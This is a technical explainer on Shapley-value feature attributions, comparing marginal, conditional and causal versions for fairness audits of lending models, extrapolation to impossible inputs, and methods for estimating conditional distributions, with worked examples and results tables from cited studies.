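Age gets 40% of the credit in both cases, but its value is larger for the lender whose model doesn't need a stand-in. Marginal values don't distinguish between the lenders either, because they are zero for age in both cases.

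The last column does separate them. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes the test behind it, which puts the protected attribute back into the regression and checks whether the other coefficients shift. The Federal Trade Commission applied the same logic in 2007 to investigate whether credit-based insurance scores were proxies for race and neighborhood income, and Colorado's insurance regulator included such a test in a draft regulation in 2023. The test requires data on outcomes and on the protected attribute, and its result depends on the regression model.

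Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, proposes a test that needs no outcomes. It flags a feature if people with some range of its values are much more likely than others to belong to the protected group. The threshold depends on the group's share of the population, $\pi$:

$$T=\frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

Here $B$ is how many times more common those values must be among members of the group than among everybody else. If the group makes up half the population, $B=19$ means the test flags a feature when at least 95% of the people with values in some range are members. If the group makes up 3%, the threshold is 37%. A feature can therefore fail even if it identifies only a few members and correlates weakly with the group. But the test doesn't use the model, so it can flag a feature that has almost no weight in the model.

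Raskutti and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which a feature is a stand-in if it carries information about the attribute that the other features lack. Neither of two identical postcode columns would count as a stand-in, because each carries the same information as the other.

The conditional value for an unread feature can change sign even when the model stays the same. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves this for a classifier applied to two datasets. In the lending example, the 4 points for age would become $-4$ in a population where the correlation was $-0.8$. Each number correctly describes what age reveals about the score in its own population, but not how the program treats age, because the program is the same in both.

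### Three questions an auditor may be asking

Whether a feature the model never reads should get credit depends on the auditor's question. An auditor may want to know whether the model uses the feature, whether the model's outputs carry information about it, or whether it causes the outcome through other features.

#### Does the model use the attribute?

When checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature, a feature the model never reads should get no credit, so marginal values are the right choice. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that a conditional explanation could wrongly suggest that a model breaks a rule against using some feature. Conditional values can also understate direct use. In Merrick and Taly's example of a rule that hires only men, conditional values give gender only half the credit.

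If an exact marginal value is not zero, the program must read the feature. The reverse does not follow, because a feature's contributions can cancel. Let sex $x_1$ and another feature $x_2$ be independent, each equal to 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the score be

$$f=x_1x_2-\tfrac12x_1$$

For the input $(1,1)$, sex adds $-0.5$ if it joins first and $+0.5$ if it joins second, so its Shapley value is zero. But changing this person's sex from 1 to $-1$ in the program would lower the score from 0.5 to $-0.5$. Raskutti and colleagues point out that a feature's causal value can also be zero when the feature has a real effect.

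A more reliable test of whether a program reads an attribute is to change the attribute for many people, keep their other inputs fixed and compare the outputs. The penalty in the census experiment measured this difference. A program with no input for the attribute cannot read it, so it does not need the test.

Even a correct attribution may change when a model with correlated features is retrained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study this problem in *The Attribution Impossibility*. If two features are interchangeable for prediction, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders, so no ranking can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties all at once. They found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets and conclude that SHAP-based audits for proxies are unreliable when features are correlated.

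That conclusion is too strong for an audit of one model. If this year's program uses income and next year's uses the debt-to-income ratio instead, two audits that disagree can both be right. The result is a good reason to repeat the audit after each retraining. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 retrained models, which gives stable values. But the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, and a rejected applicant was scored by only one of those models.

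#### Do its outputs carry information about the attribute?

An unread feature can deserve credit here, and conditional values address the question but can still fail to credit it. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the marginal and conditional values for a protected attribute are both zero for everybody, although the output depends on the attribute.

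In a version of their example, the score is a single feature $x_1$ that is equally likely to be $-2$, $-1$, 1 or 2. The protected attribute is $x_1^2$, so people with a score of 1 or $-1$ form one group and people with 2 or $-2$ form the other. The average score is zero in both groups, so learning a person's group never changes the expected score, and the protected attribute gets no credit. But if a lender approves everyone with a score above 1.5, it approves half of the second group and nobody in the first.

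Conditional values miss this because they depend on averages, and here the groups differ only in spread. If the auditor explained the approval decision instead of the score, group membership would get an attribution of 1/8 for each approved applicant. Comparing the groups' approval rates would have shown the difference without Shapley values.

Mougan and colleagues propose a different way to use Shapley values in an audit. They compute these values for every feature except the protected attribute, then train a second model to predict each person's group from the values. If the second model does better than chance, the groups differ in how their features contribute to the predictions.

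In a test on 10,000 simulated people with three features, one of them correlated with the protected group, the method detected a difference when the outcome depended on the correlated feature. When the outcome depended only on the other two, the method stayed near chance, while a check of the raw features wrongly detected a difference. On US census survey data, the method identified education as an important source of differences between racial groups.

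Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, adds that this method can catch a model that favors a group on one feature and disfavors it on another. The two effects may cancel, so the groups' outcomes look the same.

The method is strict, though. A linear model's marginal values are shifted and rescaled copies of its features, so the second model can succeed whenever the linear model reads a feature that differs between groups. The method would flag both lenders in the earlier comparison, including the one whose credit history data predict repayment in their own right.

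#### Does the attribute cause the outcome through other features?

An unread feature should get credit here only if it influences features that the model reads, which requires causal values. Age plausibly lengthens credit history, since older people have had more time to borrow, and credit history does not affect age. As in the earlier chain and confounder examples, the causal value for age is 4 if this effect produces the whole correlation between age and credit history, and 0 if a hidden common cause does. The 4 is only half the effect of age on the expected score, because credit history is also on the list of features being explained.

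Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, estimates such effects without Shapley values. In the data, 89,465 mortgage applications in New York State from 2022, the racial gap in denial rates is 7.9 percentage points. Rajamanickam attributes about 77% of the gap, or 6.1 points, to the effect of race on financial features such as the debt-to-income ratio, and describes the rest as a lower bound on direct discrimination.

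Rajamanickam calls the larger part invisible to SHAP. This is true of marginal Shapley values, which contain no indirect effects, but causal Shapley values would include some of it. The study also explains lenders' actual decisions, which is a different task from explaining one program's output.

The proof behind the split has a gap. It allows hidden factors, such as inherited wealth, to affect both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision, but then assumes that the denial rate among applicants with certain finances shows what would happen if others had the same finances. A hidden factor can make those two rates differ. The analysis also treats neighborhood characteristics as coming before race, although race can affect where people live, so adjusting for neighborhood may remove part of the indirect effect. The 77% is best read as an estimate that depends on strong assumptions about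 hidden factors and neighborhood.

Even a correct causal split between direct and indirect effects would leave open which effects count legally as disparate treatment. Rajamanickam equates direct effects with disparate treatment and effects through financial features with a form of disparate impact. Sharma's definition of disparate treatment includes the use of stand-ins, so some indirect effects could fall under it. Someone still has to decide which features a lender may use despite differences between groups. Credit scores differ between groups, for example, but Sharma notes that people in the industry accept them as posing no disparate treatment risk.

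## Whether it matters that the model is run on combinations that never occur

Marginal Shapley values are always zero for features the model doesn't use, but computing them requires running the model on combinations of values that no real case has.

Suppose a model uses people's age and whether they have a driving licence to predict how many kilometers they travel each day, and 70% of the people in the data have a licence. When we know only that a person is nine years old, the marginal version copies the licence field from random people, so 70% of the inputs it creates describe a nine-year-old with a licence.

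No nine-year-old in the data has a licence, and training only corrects errors on people in the data. Two models could agree on everyone in the data, including 5 km for a nine-year-old without a licence, yet output 5 km and 40 km for a nine-year-old with one. Then $v(\{\text{age}\})$ is 5 for the first model and 29.5 for the second. Age joins first in half of the orders, so its attribution differs by 12.25 km between the two models, even though no accuracy test could distinguish them.

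The causal version can also produce combinations that never occur. Giving somebody a licence does not change their age, so when only the licence is known, the causal version draws ages from the whole population, including children.

### How models extrapolate

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied this problem in an older method called permutation importance, which shuffles one column of the data and measures how much accuracy the model loses. Shuffling combines values from different rows, as the marginal version does. If a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. (The published version of the paper is *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, by Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021).)

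In their main simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had equal weights, and two of these, $x_1$ and $x_2$, had a correlation of 0.9. Shuffling ranked the five features equally for a linear model. For random forests and neural networks, it ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above the other three, and often above a feature whose weight was 20% larger.

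A smaller simulation shows why. The outcome was $x_1$ plus noise, and $x_2$ had no effect on it but again had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$, so the data had almost no rows in the corner with a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$. A tree in a random forest predicts the average outcome of the training rows that its splits group with the input. For an input in that corner, some trees used rows with a high $x_1$, while others used rows with a low $x_2$, whose $x_1$ and therefore outcomes were also low. Changing $x_2$ thus changed the forest's prediction. Neural networks failed differently, with the predictions of 100 networks varying much more in such corners than where there were data.

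Using a simple model does not always prevent extreme attributions. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) modelled Boston house prices with a linear regression that included products of pairs of features. It explained 92% of the variance in the test data. For one house worth 8.8 (in thousands of dollars), the model predicted 6.0, but the marginal attribution to the property tax rate was 448. The average price was 22.5, so the other features' attributions had to add up to about $-465$. The model predicted a price of about $-1{,}000$ for one of the completed inputs used in the calculation.

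Extrapolation had little effect on a neural network and a random forest trained on data from the same houses. The harm from impossible inputs therefore depends on how the particular model extrapolates, which a good test score doesn't show.

### Outliers made by the explanation

Frye and colleagues tested whether such inputs lead to wrong explanations in a case where the right answer is clear. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. The other 1% were outliers, whose first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a model that scores how unusual an input is, identified the outliers with 100% accuracy at every noise level.

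These points are outliers because of their first five features, so Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless those five had the largest Shapley values. About a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations, for which Frye and colleagues could sample from the exact distribution, were wrong far less often.

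An outlier whose first five features are near 0 and whose other 15 are near 1 shows how the errors arise. If feature 7 joins first, the marginal version keeps its value near 1 and copies the other 19 features from a random point. About half the time those features are near 0, so feature 7 differs from all the others and the forest's score rises. Feature 7 then gets credit for making the point unusual, although feature 7 itself is not unusual. The conditional version copies the 19 features from a point whose feature 7 is also near 1, so they are nearly always near 1 too.

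This is stronger evidence than the experiments that measured error against one version's own definition, because the standard of correctness comes from how the data were made. Editing a point supports this standard, since moving one of its first five features toward 1 makes the point more ordinary.

Frye and colleagues blame the errors on uncontrolled model behavior away from the data. This seems at least partly wrong, because a point with one feature out of line with the rest is unusual, and the forest is right to give it a high score. A model can therefore behave sensibly everywhere and still get a misleading marginal explanation, because the explanation compares the input with points that don't exist. Outlier detection is also close to a worst case for marginal explanations, since mixing the features of two ordinary points creates the kind of point the model is supposed to detect.

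### A feature that seems to reduce accuracy

As in their drug-consumption check, Frye and colleagues used average attributions to divide a neural network's accuracy among its features. The network classified abalone, a kind of shellfish, as older or younger than the median age, and was right 78% of the time. Seven of its eight features were lengths and weights, which are closely correlated. One feature had a large negative average under the marginal distribution, as if the network would do better without it. All the averages were positive under the conditional distribution.

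They illustrate the problem with disease severity, treatment intensity and deaths. To put numbers on it, suppose half of the patients are severely ill, and 90% of patients get the treatment that matches their condition: intensive if severe, light if mild. Let the model output the true risk of death,

$$f=0.2+0.6\,(\text{severe})-0.1\,(\text{intensive treatment})$$

where each term in brackets is 1 or 0. The averages are:

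| Version | Severity | Treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.156 | $-0.019$ | 0.137 |
| Conditional | 0.100 | 0.037 | 0.137 |

Intensive treatment lowers the predicted risk, but patients who get it die more often because they are sicker. The treatment's direct effect therefore usually moves the prediction away from the actual outcome, which makes the marginal average negative. The model would still be slightly less accurate without the treatment feature.

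Frye and colleagues attribute the negative value to the weight that marginal averaging gives to rare combinations. But in this example, the model's output is exactly right for those combinations too. The negative value correctly summarizes the direct effects of treatment but is a poor measure of how useful the feature is. The abalone network may likewise use one measurement to correct another, so its negative value does not show that the network behaves badly on unrealistic shellfish.

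### Is the model at fault?

A supporter of the marginal version can answer that the program does behave this way. The Boston regression would predict $-1{,}000$ if somebody typed in those values, and an accurate explanation of the program should reflect this. On this view, the fault lies with the model, or with data too sparse to determine its predictions. Hooker and Mentch's simulations give this reply some support. The ranking is correct when the features are shuffled in the true formula, so the wrong rankings came from the fitted models.

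The reply is good enough for an engineer who worries about faulty sensors or badly completed forms, but it is less helpful to people who will only use the model on realistic inputs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) considers two features that are always equal and models that are constant on each cell of a grid. It proves that someone who already knows a prediction learns nothing from its marginal explanation about how the model treats other real inputs. Whatever the model does on those inputs, one can choose its outputs on combinations that never occur so that the explanation stays the same.

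Even Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, who rejects the conditional version, regards extrapolation as a defect of the marginal one. In the example there, $x_1$ follows a standard Gaussian distribution, and $x_2$ is 1 when $x_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The model is a line that changes slope at zero. With a slope of 1 below zero and 3 above, it is

$$f=x_1+2x_1x_2$$

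A positive $x_1$ with $x_2=0$ is impossible, as is a negative $x_1$ with $x_2=1$. A regression extends its straight lines into these regions, while a decision tree that splits on $x_2$ first gives a constant output there. Another tree could fit the data equally well without using $x_2$ at all. If all three models match $f$ on real inputs, the attributions at $(-1,0)$ are:

| Model | Marginal, $x_1$ | Marginal, $x_2$ | Conditional, $x_1$ | Conditional, $x_2$ |
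|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | $-1.90$ | 0.10 | $-1.00$ | $-0.80$ |
| Tree that splits on $x_2$ first | $-0.95$ | $-0.85$ | $-1.00$ | $-0.80$ |
| Tree that ignores $x_2$ | $-1.80$ | 0 | $-1.00$ | $-0.80$ |

#### Comparing people of the same age

Rozenfeld proposes a "stratified" method that avoids the impossible regions, and tries it on about 680,000 French car insurance policies. The model predicts how often a driver makes claims. Two of its features are the driver's age and a score called bonus-malus. The score starts at 100 and takes years of driving to fall to 50, so very young drivers rarely have one near 50.

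The stratified method draws values for the dropped features only from drivers of the same age, so each age group has its own average prediction. It attributes the difference between that average and the overall one to age, because age influences the bonus-malus score and not the reverse. Compared with ordinary marginal values, the attributions to bonus-malus changed considerably, while those to the other features stayed nearly the same.

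In the example with two slopes, the stratified values equal the asymmetric Shapley values, which use conditional averages. Drawing only from people of the same age is a form of conditioning, so Rozenfeld avoids impossible inputs by bringing back part of the method that the earlier paper rejected, along with a causal assumption. The approach is practical when one feature is responsible for most of the impossible inputs. If several features are responsible, few people would match on all of them.

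### ManifoldShap: discarding implausible inputs

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, offer a compromise that they call ManifoldShap. It draws the dropped features as usual, discards completed inputs outside a chosen region $Z$, and averages the model's output over the rest. Applied to the marginal version, the value function is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\;\big|\;(x_S,X_{\bar S})\in Z\big]$$

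where $X_{\bar S}$ follows its marginal distribution. One can restrict the causal version in the same way. The region might include every input whose probability density exceeds some threshold, or it might be the smallest region that holds, say, 99% of the data. Another option is to train a classifier to tell real rows from rows with randomly altered values.

The main benefit is robustness to the model's behavior outside $Z$. If two models never differ by more than $\delta$ inside $Z$, their value functions never differ by more than $\delta$ either. Taufiq and colleagues also prove that, by a standard measure of distance, no other reference distribution with this guarantee is closer to the unrestricted one.

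One test started with the model $f=x_1$, which does not use $x_2$, on features with a correlation of 0.85. The altered model adds $5x_2$ outside a region that holds 99.9% of the data. The table gives the share of 500 points for which $x_2$ got the larger attribution. "Unrestricted" means the values the paper calls "interventional", which can be marginal or causal.

| Method | Original model | Altered model |
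|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0% | over 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

For the original model, the share was over 30% with conditional values.

They also repeated an attack by Slack and colleagues on data about 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. A classifier used only race for realistic inputs and switched to two invented columns for unrealistic ones. The marginal explanations ranked the invented columns first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and the invented columns first for none. However, the attack switched columns at the edge of the same region $Z$ that ManifoldShap used. A real auditor would not know where a dishonest developer had set the switch, and ManifoldShap does not protect against changes inside $Z$.

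#### Unread features get credit again

The 4% in the table comes from a cost that the earlier example makes easy to see. Let $f=10x_2$, with $x_1$ unread and a correlation of 0.8, and let $Z$ contain the inputs where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by at most some width. When only $x_1=1$ is known, ManifoldShap discards draws of $x_2$ far from 1, which raises $v(\{1\})$ above zero. At $(1,1)$ the results are:

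| Largest difference allowed | Share of real data inside $Z$ | Attribution to $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| no limit (marginal) | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 89% | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 4.6 |

A fairly narrow region gives most of the conditional attribution of 4, and a narrower one gives more than 4. The attribution to $x_1$ now depends on a width that the user has to choose.

Taufiq and colleagues prove that an unread feature gets zero if $Z$ is a box, that is, if it sets a separate range for each feature. But a box cannot exclude a nine-year-old with a licence, because the age and the licence are each normal on their own. The guarantee therefore holds where the restriction does not exclude impossible combinations. In other cases, they defend giving credit to unread features on the grounds that a model that reads the feature could behave identically inside $Z$. This resembles the argument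 from equivalent models for the conditional version.

They acknowledge that the results move further from the unrestricted values when the data occupy a thin region, which is also when marginal averaging produces the most unrealistic inputs. Sarpong and Commey also object that methods that keep to the data manifold need an additional model of the data, which may itself be unfaithful. In ManifoldShap, misjudging which inputs are plausible changes which ones count in every average.

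### Joint-baseline values: weighting by density

Instead of discarding unlikely inputs, Yeh and colleagues give them less weight. Their joint-baseline value function is

$$v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\,p(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$$

where $x'$ is a chosen reference input and $p$ is the probability density of the completed input. The result is the same as computing baseline Shapley values for the product $f\cdot p$ instead of for $f$. A variant averages over many reference inputs.

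One axiom behind their uniqueness theorem is a form of robustness. If $|f_1-f_2|\,p\le\varepsilon$ for every input, the two models' value functions may differ by at most a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$. Models can then differ greatly on very unlikely inputs with little effect on the explanation. Conditional values fail this condition because they divide by $p(x_S)$, which magnifies changes to the model where the known values are rare.

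Yeh and colleagues tested this on US census data with a network they had biased by sex. They retrained it to reverse the effect of sex on unrealistic inputs, while keeping its predictions the same for over 99% of the people in the test set. The marginal and baseline values for sex became negative, and the conditional values fell by more than half. The joint-baseline values fell only slightly.

The conditional values probably fell because of how they were estimated. The predictions hardly changed, so under the bound that Miroshnikov and colleagues proved, exact conditional values would hardly have changed on average. Yeh and colleagues also altered the auxiliary model that computes one of the two conditional estimates.

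Taufiq and colleagues object that joint-baseline values explain the product $f\cdot p$ rather than the model $f$. In their example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard Gaussian features and the model is $f=e^{x_1^2/2}$. As $x_1$ moves away from zero, the density falls by the same factor as $f$ rises, so the product depends only on $x_2$. All the credit therefore goes to $x_2$, which the model ignores.

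For a model that always outputs 1, the joint-baseline attributions add up to $p(x)-p(x')$, so features get credit for making the input common or rare even though they never change the output. Joint-baseline attributions also don't add up to the difference between two predictions, so a lender could not use them to divide the 0.14 by which an applicant's score exceeds the average.

A test on photographs supports the objection. Yeh and colleagues removed pixels in order of their Shapley values and recorded how quickly a measure of the image fell. They summarized each curve by the area under it, where a smaller area means a better ranking:

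| Method | Model output times density | Model output alone |
|---|---|---|
| Joint-baseline | 0.207 | 0.549 |
| Baseline | 0.270 | 0.504 |
| Conditional | 0.348 | 0.556 |

The joint-baseline ranking was the best for the product but not for the model's own output.

### Replacing words and pixels

Frye and colleagues explained a network that recognized handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. The marginal version fills in dropped pixels with pieces of another digit, and the result often looks like neither digit. The marginal explanations spread weak credit over the whole image, while the conditional ones traced the strokes of the digit. Most of the marginal credit came from large sets of known pixels, because the network could recognize the spliced images only when few pixels had been replaced.

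Clearer pictures are not necessarily more accurate, but the finding about large sets means that much of the marginal calculation used images on which the network could not perform its task. Filling the gaps with a single color doesn't solve this. Yeh and colleagues point out that if a classifier tends to label images with many random black pixels as dogs, that tendency could strongly affect the explanation for a picture of a real dog.

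With text, even realistic replacement words can produce a misleading explanation. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* examines the review "plot is fun but confusing", which a language model classifies as negative. The paper treats as correct a ranking in which "confusing" contributes most to the negative label and "plot" comes second. Neither random replacement words nor words chosen to fit the context reliably reproduced this ranking.

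The classifier gives "plot is fun but brief" a 3% probability of being negative. A context-based replacement of "plot" with "practice" raises this to 51%. Compared with "practice", "plot" appears to make the review more positive. The new sentence is grammatical, but "practice" has its own effect on the classifier, so the comparison does not show what happens when "plot" is missing.

The paper proposes preferring replacements that reveal nothing about the label, so that $p(y\mid x'_i)=p(y)$ for a replacement $x'_i$ and label $y$. It approximates this condition by weighting replacements according to uncertainty about the label. The reference distribution then depends on the classification task as well as the text, so the same sentence would need different replacements for sentiment and for topic. The paper notes that the condition is not sufficient, because a word that is uninformative alone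 may be informative in combination with others. For example, "not" reveals little about a review's sentiment by itself but can reverse the meaning of the words after it.

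## How well the conditional distribution can be estimated, and what software computes

Conditional Shapley values require data on people who match the applicant on the known features, and such people quickly become scarce as more features are known. A model with $M$ features has $2^M-2$ sets of known features that are neither empty nor complete, each with its own conditional distribution. The five-feature loan model has 30 such sets, and a model with 20 features has more than a million.

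Sundararajan and Najmi show what goes wrong if one simply looks for exact matches. Their procedure keeps the rows of data that agree with the input on every known feature and averages the model's output over them. Suppose each of the input's values occurs nowhere else in the data, which is common with continuous features. Then knowing any one feature leaves only the input's own row. Whichever feature joins first moves $v$ all the way from the average to the prediction, and the rest add nothing. Since each feature comes first equally often,

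$$\phi_j=\frac{f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]}{M}$$

for every feature. In the loan example, each of the five features would get 0.028, whatever the model did with them. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a tiny amount of noise in their diabetes data would make all ten attributions identical.

They tried accepting near matches, within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations on each known feature. The attributions depended on the tolerance, and it was unclear which to use. Near matches also become scarce as more features are known. About 8% of people lie within 0.1 standard deviations of the average on a Gaussian feature. For a patient who is average on several independent features, about 35 of the 442 patients would match on one feature, about three on two features, and probably none on three features.

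Every practical estimator therefore adds an assumption about how the features behave where there are few or no matching rows.

### Drawing the dropped features

The simplest estimator that Aas and colleagues propose assumes that all the features together follow a Gaussian distribution. One estimates the averages $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds the variances and covariances, from the training data. The dropped features then have the conditional mean

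$$\mu_{\bar S\mid S}=\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S-\mu_S)$$

The last factor is how far the known values are from their averages. The matrices in front of it convert that distance into an expected shift in the dropped features, without counting overlapping information twice. For example, take three features with averages of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between every pair. If $x_1=1$ is known, the expected value of $x_3$ is 0.8. Learning that $x_2=1$ too raises it only to 0.89, because $x_2$ adds little information beyond $x_1$. The spread around the expected value depends on which features are known but not on their values. The variance of $x_3$ falls from 1 to 0.36 when $x_1$ is known, and to 0.29 when $x_2$ is known too. One draws the dropped features from this distribution many times, runs the model on each completed input and averages the outputs.

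Real features are often skewed, and a Gaussian distribution can produce impossible values such as a negative number of accounts. The Gaussian copula method avoids this by working with ranks:

1. Replace each value by the point on the standard bell curve with the same rank. The median income becomes 0, and an income higher than 84% of the others becomes 1.
2. Draw the dropped features on this scale with the Gaussian method.
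3. Convert the draws back to the values with those ranks in the data.

Each feature keeps its own distribution, but the method still assumes that the dependence between features has the Gaussian form.

Aas and colleagues' third method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It uses actual rows of data and gives more weight to those that resemble the input on the known features. The weight of row $i$ is

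$$w_i=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{D_S(x,x^i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

where $D_S$ is a distance that allows for the features' scales and correlations. The estimate of $v(S)$ is the weighted average of the model's outputs, with the known features held at the input's values and the dropped ones copied from each row. Everything depends on the bandwidth $\sigma$. If it is very large, all rows count equally and the result is the marginal value. If it is very small and the input is itself a row of the training data, only that row counts, which brings back the equal split of credit.

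Two other methods can handle categorical features, such as occupation, as well as numerical ones. One fits a conditional inference tree for each set $S$. The tree uses significance tests to choose how to split the data on the known features, and the method copies values for the dropped features from rows in the same leaf as the input. The other trains a single neural network, a variational autoencoder, for all the sets. The method hides random features during training, and the network learns to generate plausible values for them.

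These methods model the features, not the predictions, so one can reuse the draws for any other model that takes the same features. The causal version also samples from conditional distributions, so errors in estimating those distributions affect it too.

### Predicting the output directly

The conditional value function is the best prediction of the model's output given the known features. One can therefore skip the sampling and train a regression to predict $f(x)$ from $x_S$.

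Fitting a separate regression for each set of features requires training $2^M-2$ regressions. The alternative is one surrogate regression with $2M$ inputs. The first $M$ inputs hold the feature values, with zeros in place of the missing ones, and the other $M$ record which features are missing, which distinguishes a real zero from a missing value. The training data then contain every row once for each set, so a thousand rows with eight features become 254,000.

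Unlike the sampling methods, these regressions are tied to one model. If the lender retrains the loan model, it must train them again.

### Which estimator comes closest

Measuring an estimator's accuracy requires the true conditional values, so researchers simulate features from a known distribution. Aas and colleagues used three and ten features and trained each model on 2,000 rows. The Gaussian estimator was generally the most accurate when the features were Gaussian. Distance weighting was the most accurate when the three features formed two separate clusters, which a single Gaussian cannot represent.

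The hardest test had ten skewed features with many extreme values, and the model was a set of boosted decision trees. The table gives the average absolute error per attribution:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Marginal (Kernel SHAP) | 1.182 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Distance weighting | 0.307 |
| Distance weighting for up to three known features, Gaussian for more | 0.199 |

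The marginal figure mostly reflects that marginal values are a different quantity from conditional values. The other methods all estimate conditional values, so they can be compared fairly with one another. The combination performed best because distance weighting works well when few features are known but finds too few similar rows when many are.

Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) ran a broader comparison in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*. They simulated eight Gaussian features with a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 between neighbours, trained models on 1,000 rows and explained 250 predictions. The models ranged from a linear one to nonlinear ones with interactions.

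Methods that assumed the correct distribution were the most accurate in most settings. When the features followed a skewed, long-tailed Burr distribution, the method that assumed this distribution did best, the autoencoder was generally second, and the Gaussian method did worse. Someone who doesn't know the distribution would do better with the autoencoder or conditional trees at low and moderate correlations. At a correlation of 0.9, separate regressions often did better, particularly projection pursuit regression, which adds up curves fitted to weighted sums of the features.

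The regression also has to be flexible enough to approximate the model. Separate linear regressions were the best method for a linear model with correlated features, but did poorly when the model contained interactions.

#### Scoring estimates on real data

The true conditional values of real data are unknown. Olsen and colleagues therefore used a score proposed by Frye and colleagues, the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the estimated $v(S)$:

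$$\mathrm{MSE}_v=\frac{1}{2^M-2}\sum_S\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(x^i)-\hat v(S,x^i)\big)^2$$

Even the exact conditional $v$ differs from the model's prediction, because it uses only some of the features. This difference adds the same amount to every method's score, so a lower score means a better estimate of $v$. The score can therefore rank methods, but it doesn't measure how close the best one is to the true $v$. Errors in $v$ may also cancel in the attributions, although in the simulations the score and the error in the attributions ranked the methods similarly.

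These are some of the scores on four datasets:

| Method | Abalone | Diabetes | Red wine | Census income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Distance weighting | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Autoencoder | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate linear regressions | 1.684 | 0.126 | 0.146 | 0.043 |
| Separate projection pursuit regressions | 1.169 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
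| Separate random forests | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Separate boosted trees | 1.190 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| Frye and colleagues' neural network | 1.244 | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.085 |

On each of the four datasets, a regression of the same type as the model scored best or tied for best. The wine model was a random forest, and separate random forests scored best there. The autoencoder was not the best method on any of them but was always fairly close, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who has no time to compare several methods.

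### When a marginal value is the better estimate

On the wine data, five of the conditional estimators, including the separate linear regressions, scored worse than the marginal method. On the census data, three of the eight conditional estimators that could run scored worse, and one had more than twice the marginal method's error. In those cases, someone who wanted conditional values would have done better to use the marginal method, even though it ignores the dependence between features.

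Correlations are weak in the wine and census datasets, averaging 0.20 in absolute value among the wine features and 0.06 among the numerical census features. The average is 0.89 among the numerical abalone features, and on that dataset even the worst conditional estimator, with a score of 5.640, did better than the marginal one.

The $10x_2$ example shows why. An estimator that puts the correlation at $\hat\rho$ instead of the true $\rho$ gives $v(\{1\})=10\hat\rho\,x_1$, with a mean squared error of $100(\hat\rho-\rho)^2$. The marginal method in effect sets $\hat\rho=0$, for an error of $100\rho^2$. Estimating the correlation helps only if

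$$|\hat\rho-\rho|<|\rho|$$

With 100 rows, an estimate of a weak correlation is typically off by about 0.1. If the true correlation is 0.05, the conditional estimate is more accurate than the marginal one about 38% of the time with 100 rows and about 97% of the time with 2,000. The simulations are consistent with this. Aas and colleagues, using 2,000 rows, found that the marginal method was less accurate than the conditional methods once the correlation passed 0.05. Olsen and colleagues found that the marginal method became relatively more accurate when they cut the training data to 100 rows.

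More data reduces this kind of error but doesn't correct a wrong assumption. For example, a linear regression will still estimate a random forest's output inaccurately, however many rows it is fitted to.

Estimation error matters most for features the model does not read. If such a feature is also independent of all the others, its exact conditional value is zero, but its estimated conditional value will usually differ from zero by chance. An auditor who finds a small conditional value for an unread protected attribute therefore has to check whether it reflects real dependence or estimation error. The estimated marginal value of an unread feature is exactly zero as long as the software uses the same background rows with and without the feature.

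### What the calculation costs

Kernel SHAP reduces the number of sets by treating the Shapley values as the solution of a weighted regression. It looks for the numbers $\phi_0,\dots,\phi_M$ that minimize

$$\sum_S k(S)\Big(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Big)^2,\qquad k(S)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

When all the sets are included, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. The empty and complete sets have infinite weights, so the sum must match exactly for those two sets. With ten features, a set of one feature has 70 times the weight of a set of five, so a random sample of sets drawn in proportion to the weights gives a good approximation. Jullum and colleagues report that drawing each set together with its complement and correcting the weights gives the same accuracy with 5% to 50% as many sets.

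This works for any reference distribution. It leaves fewer conditional distributions to estimate, but each one is as difficult as before.

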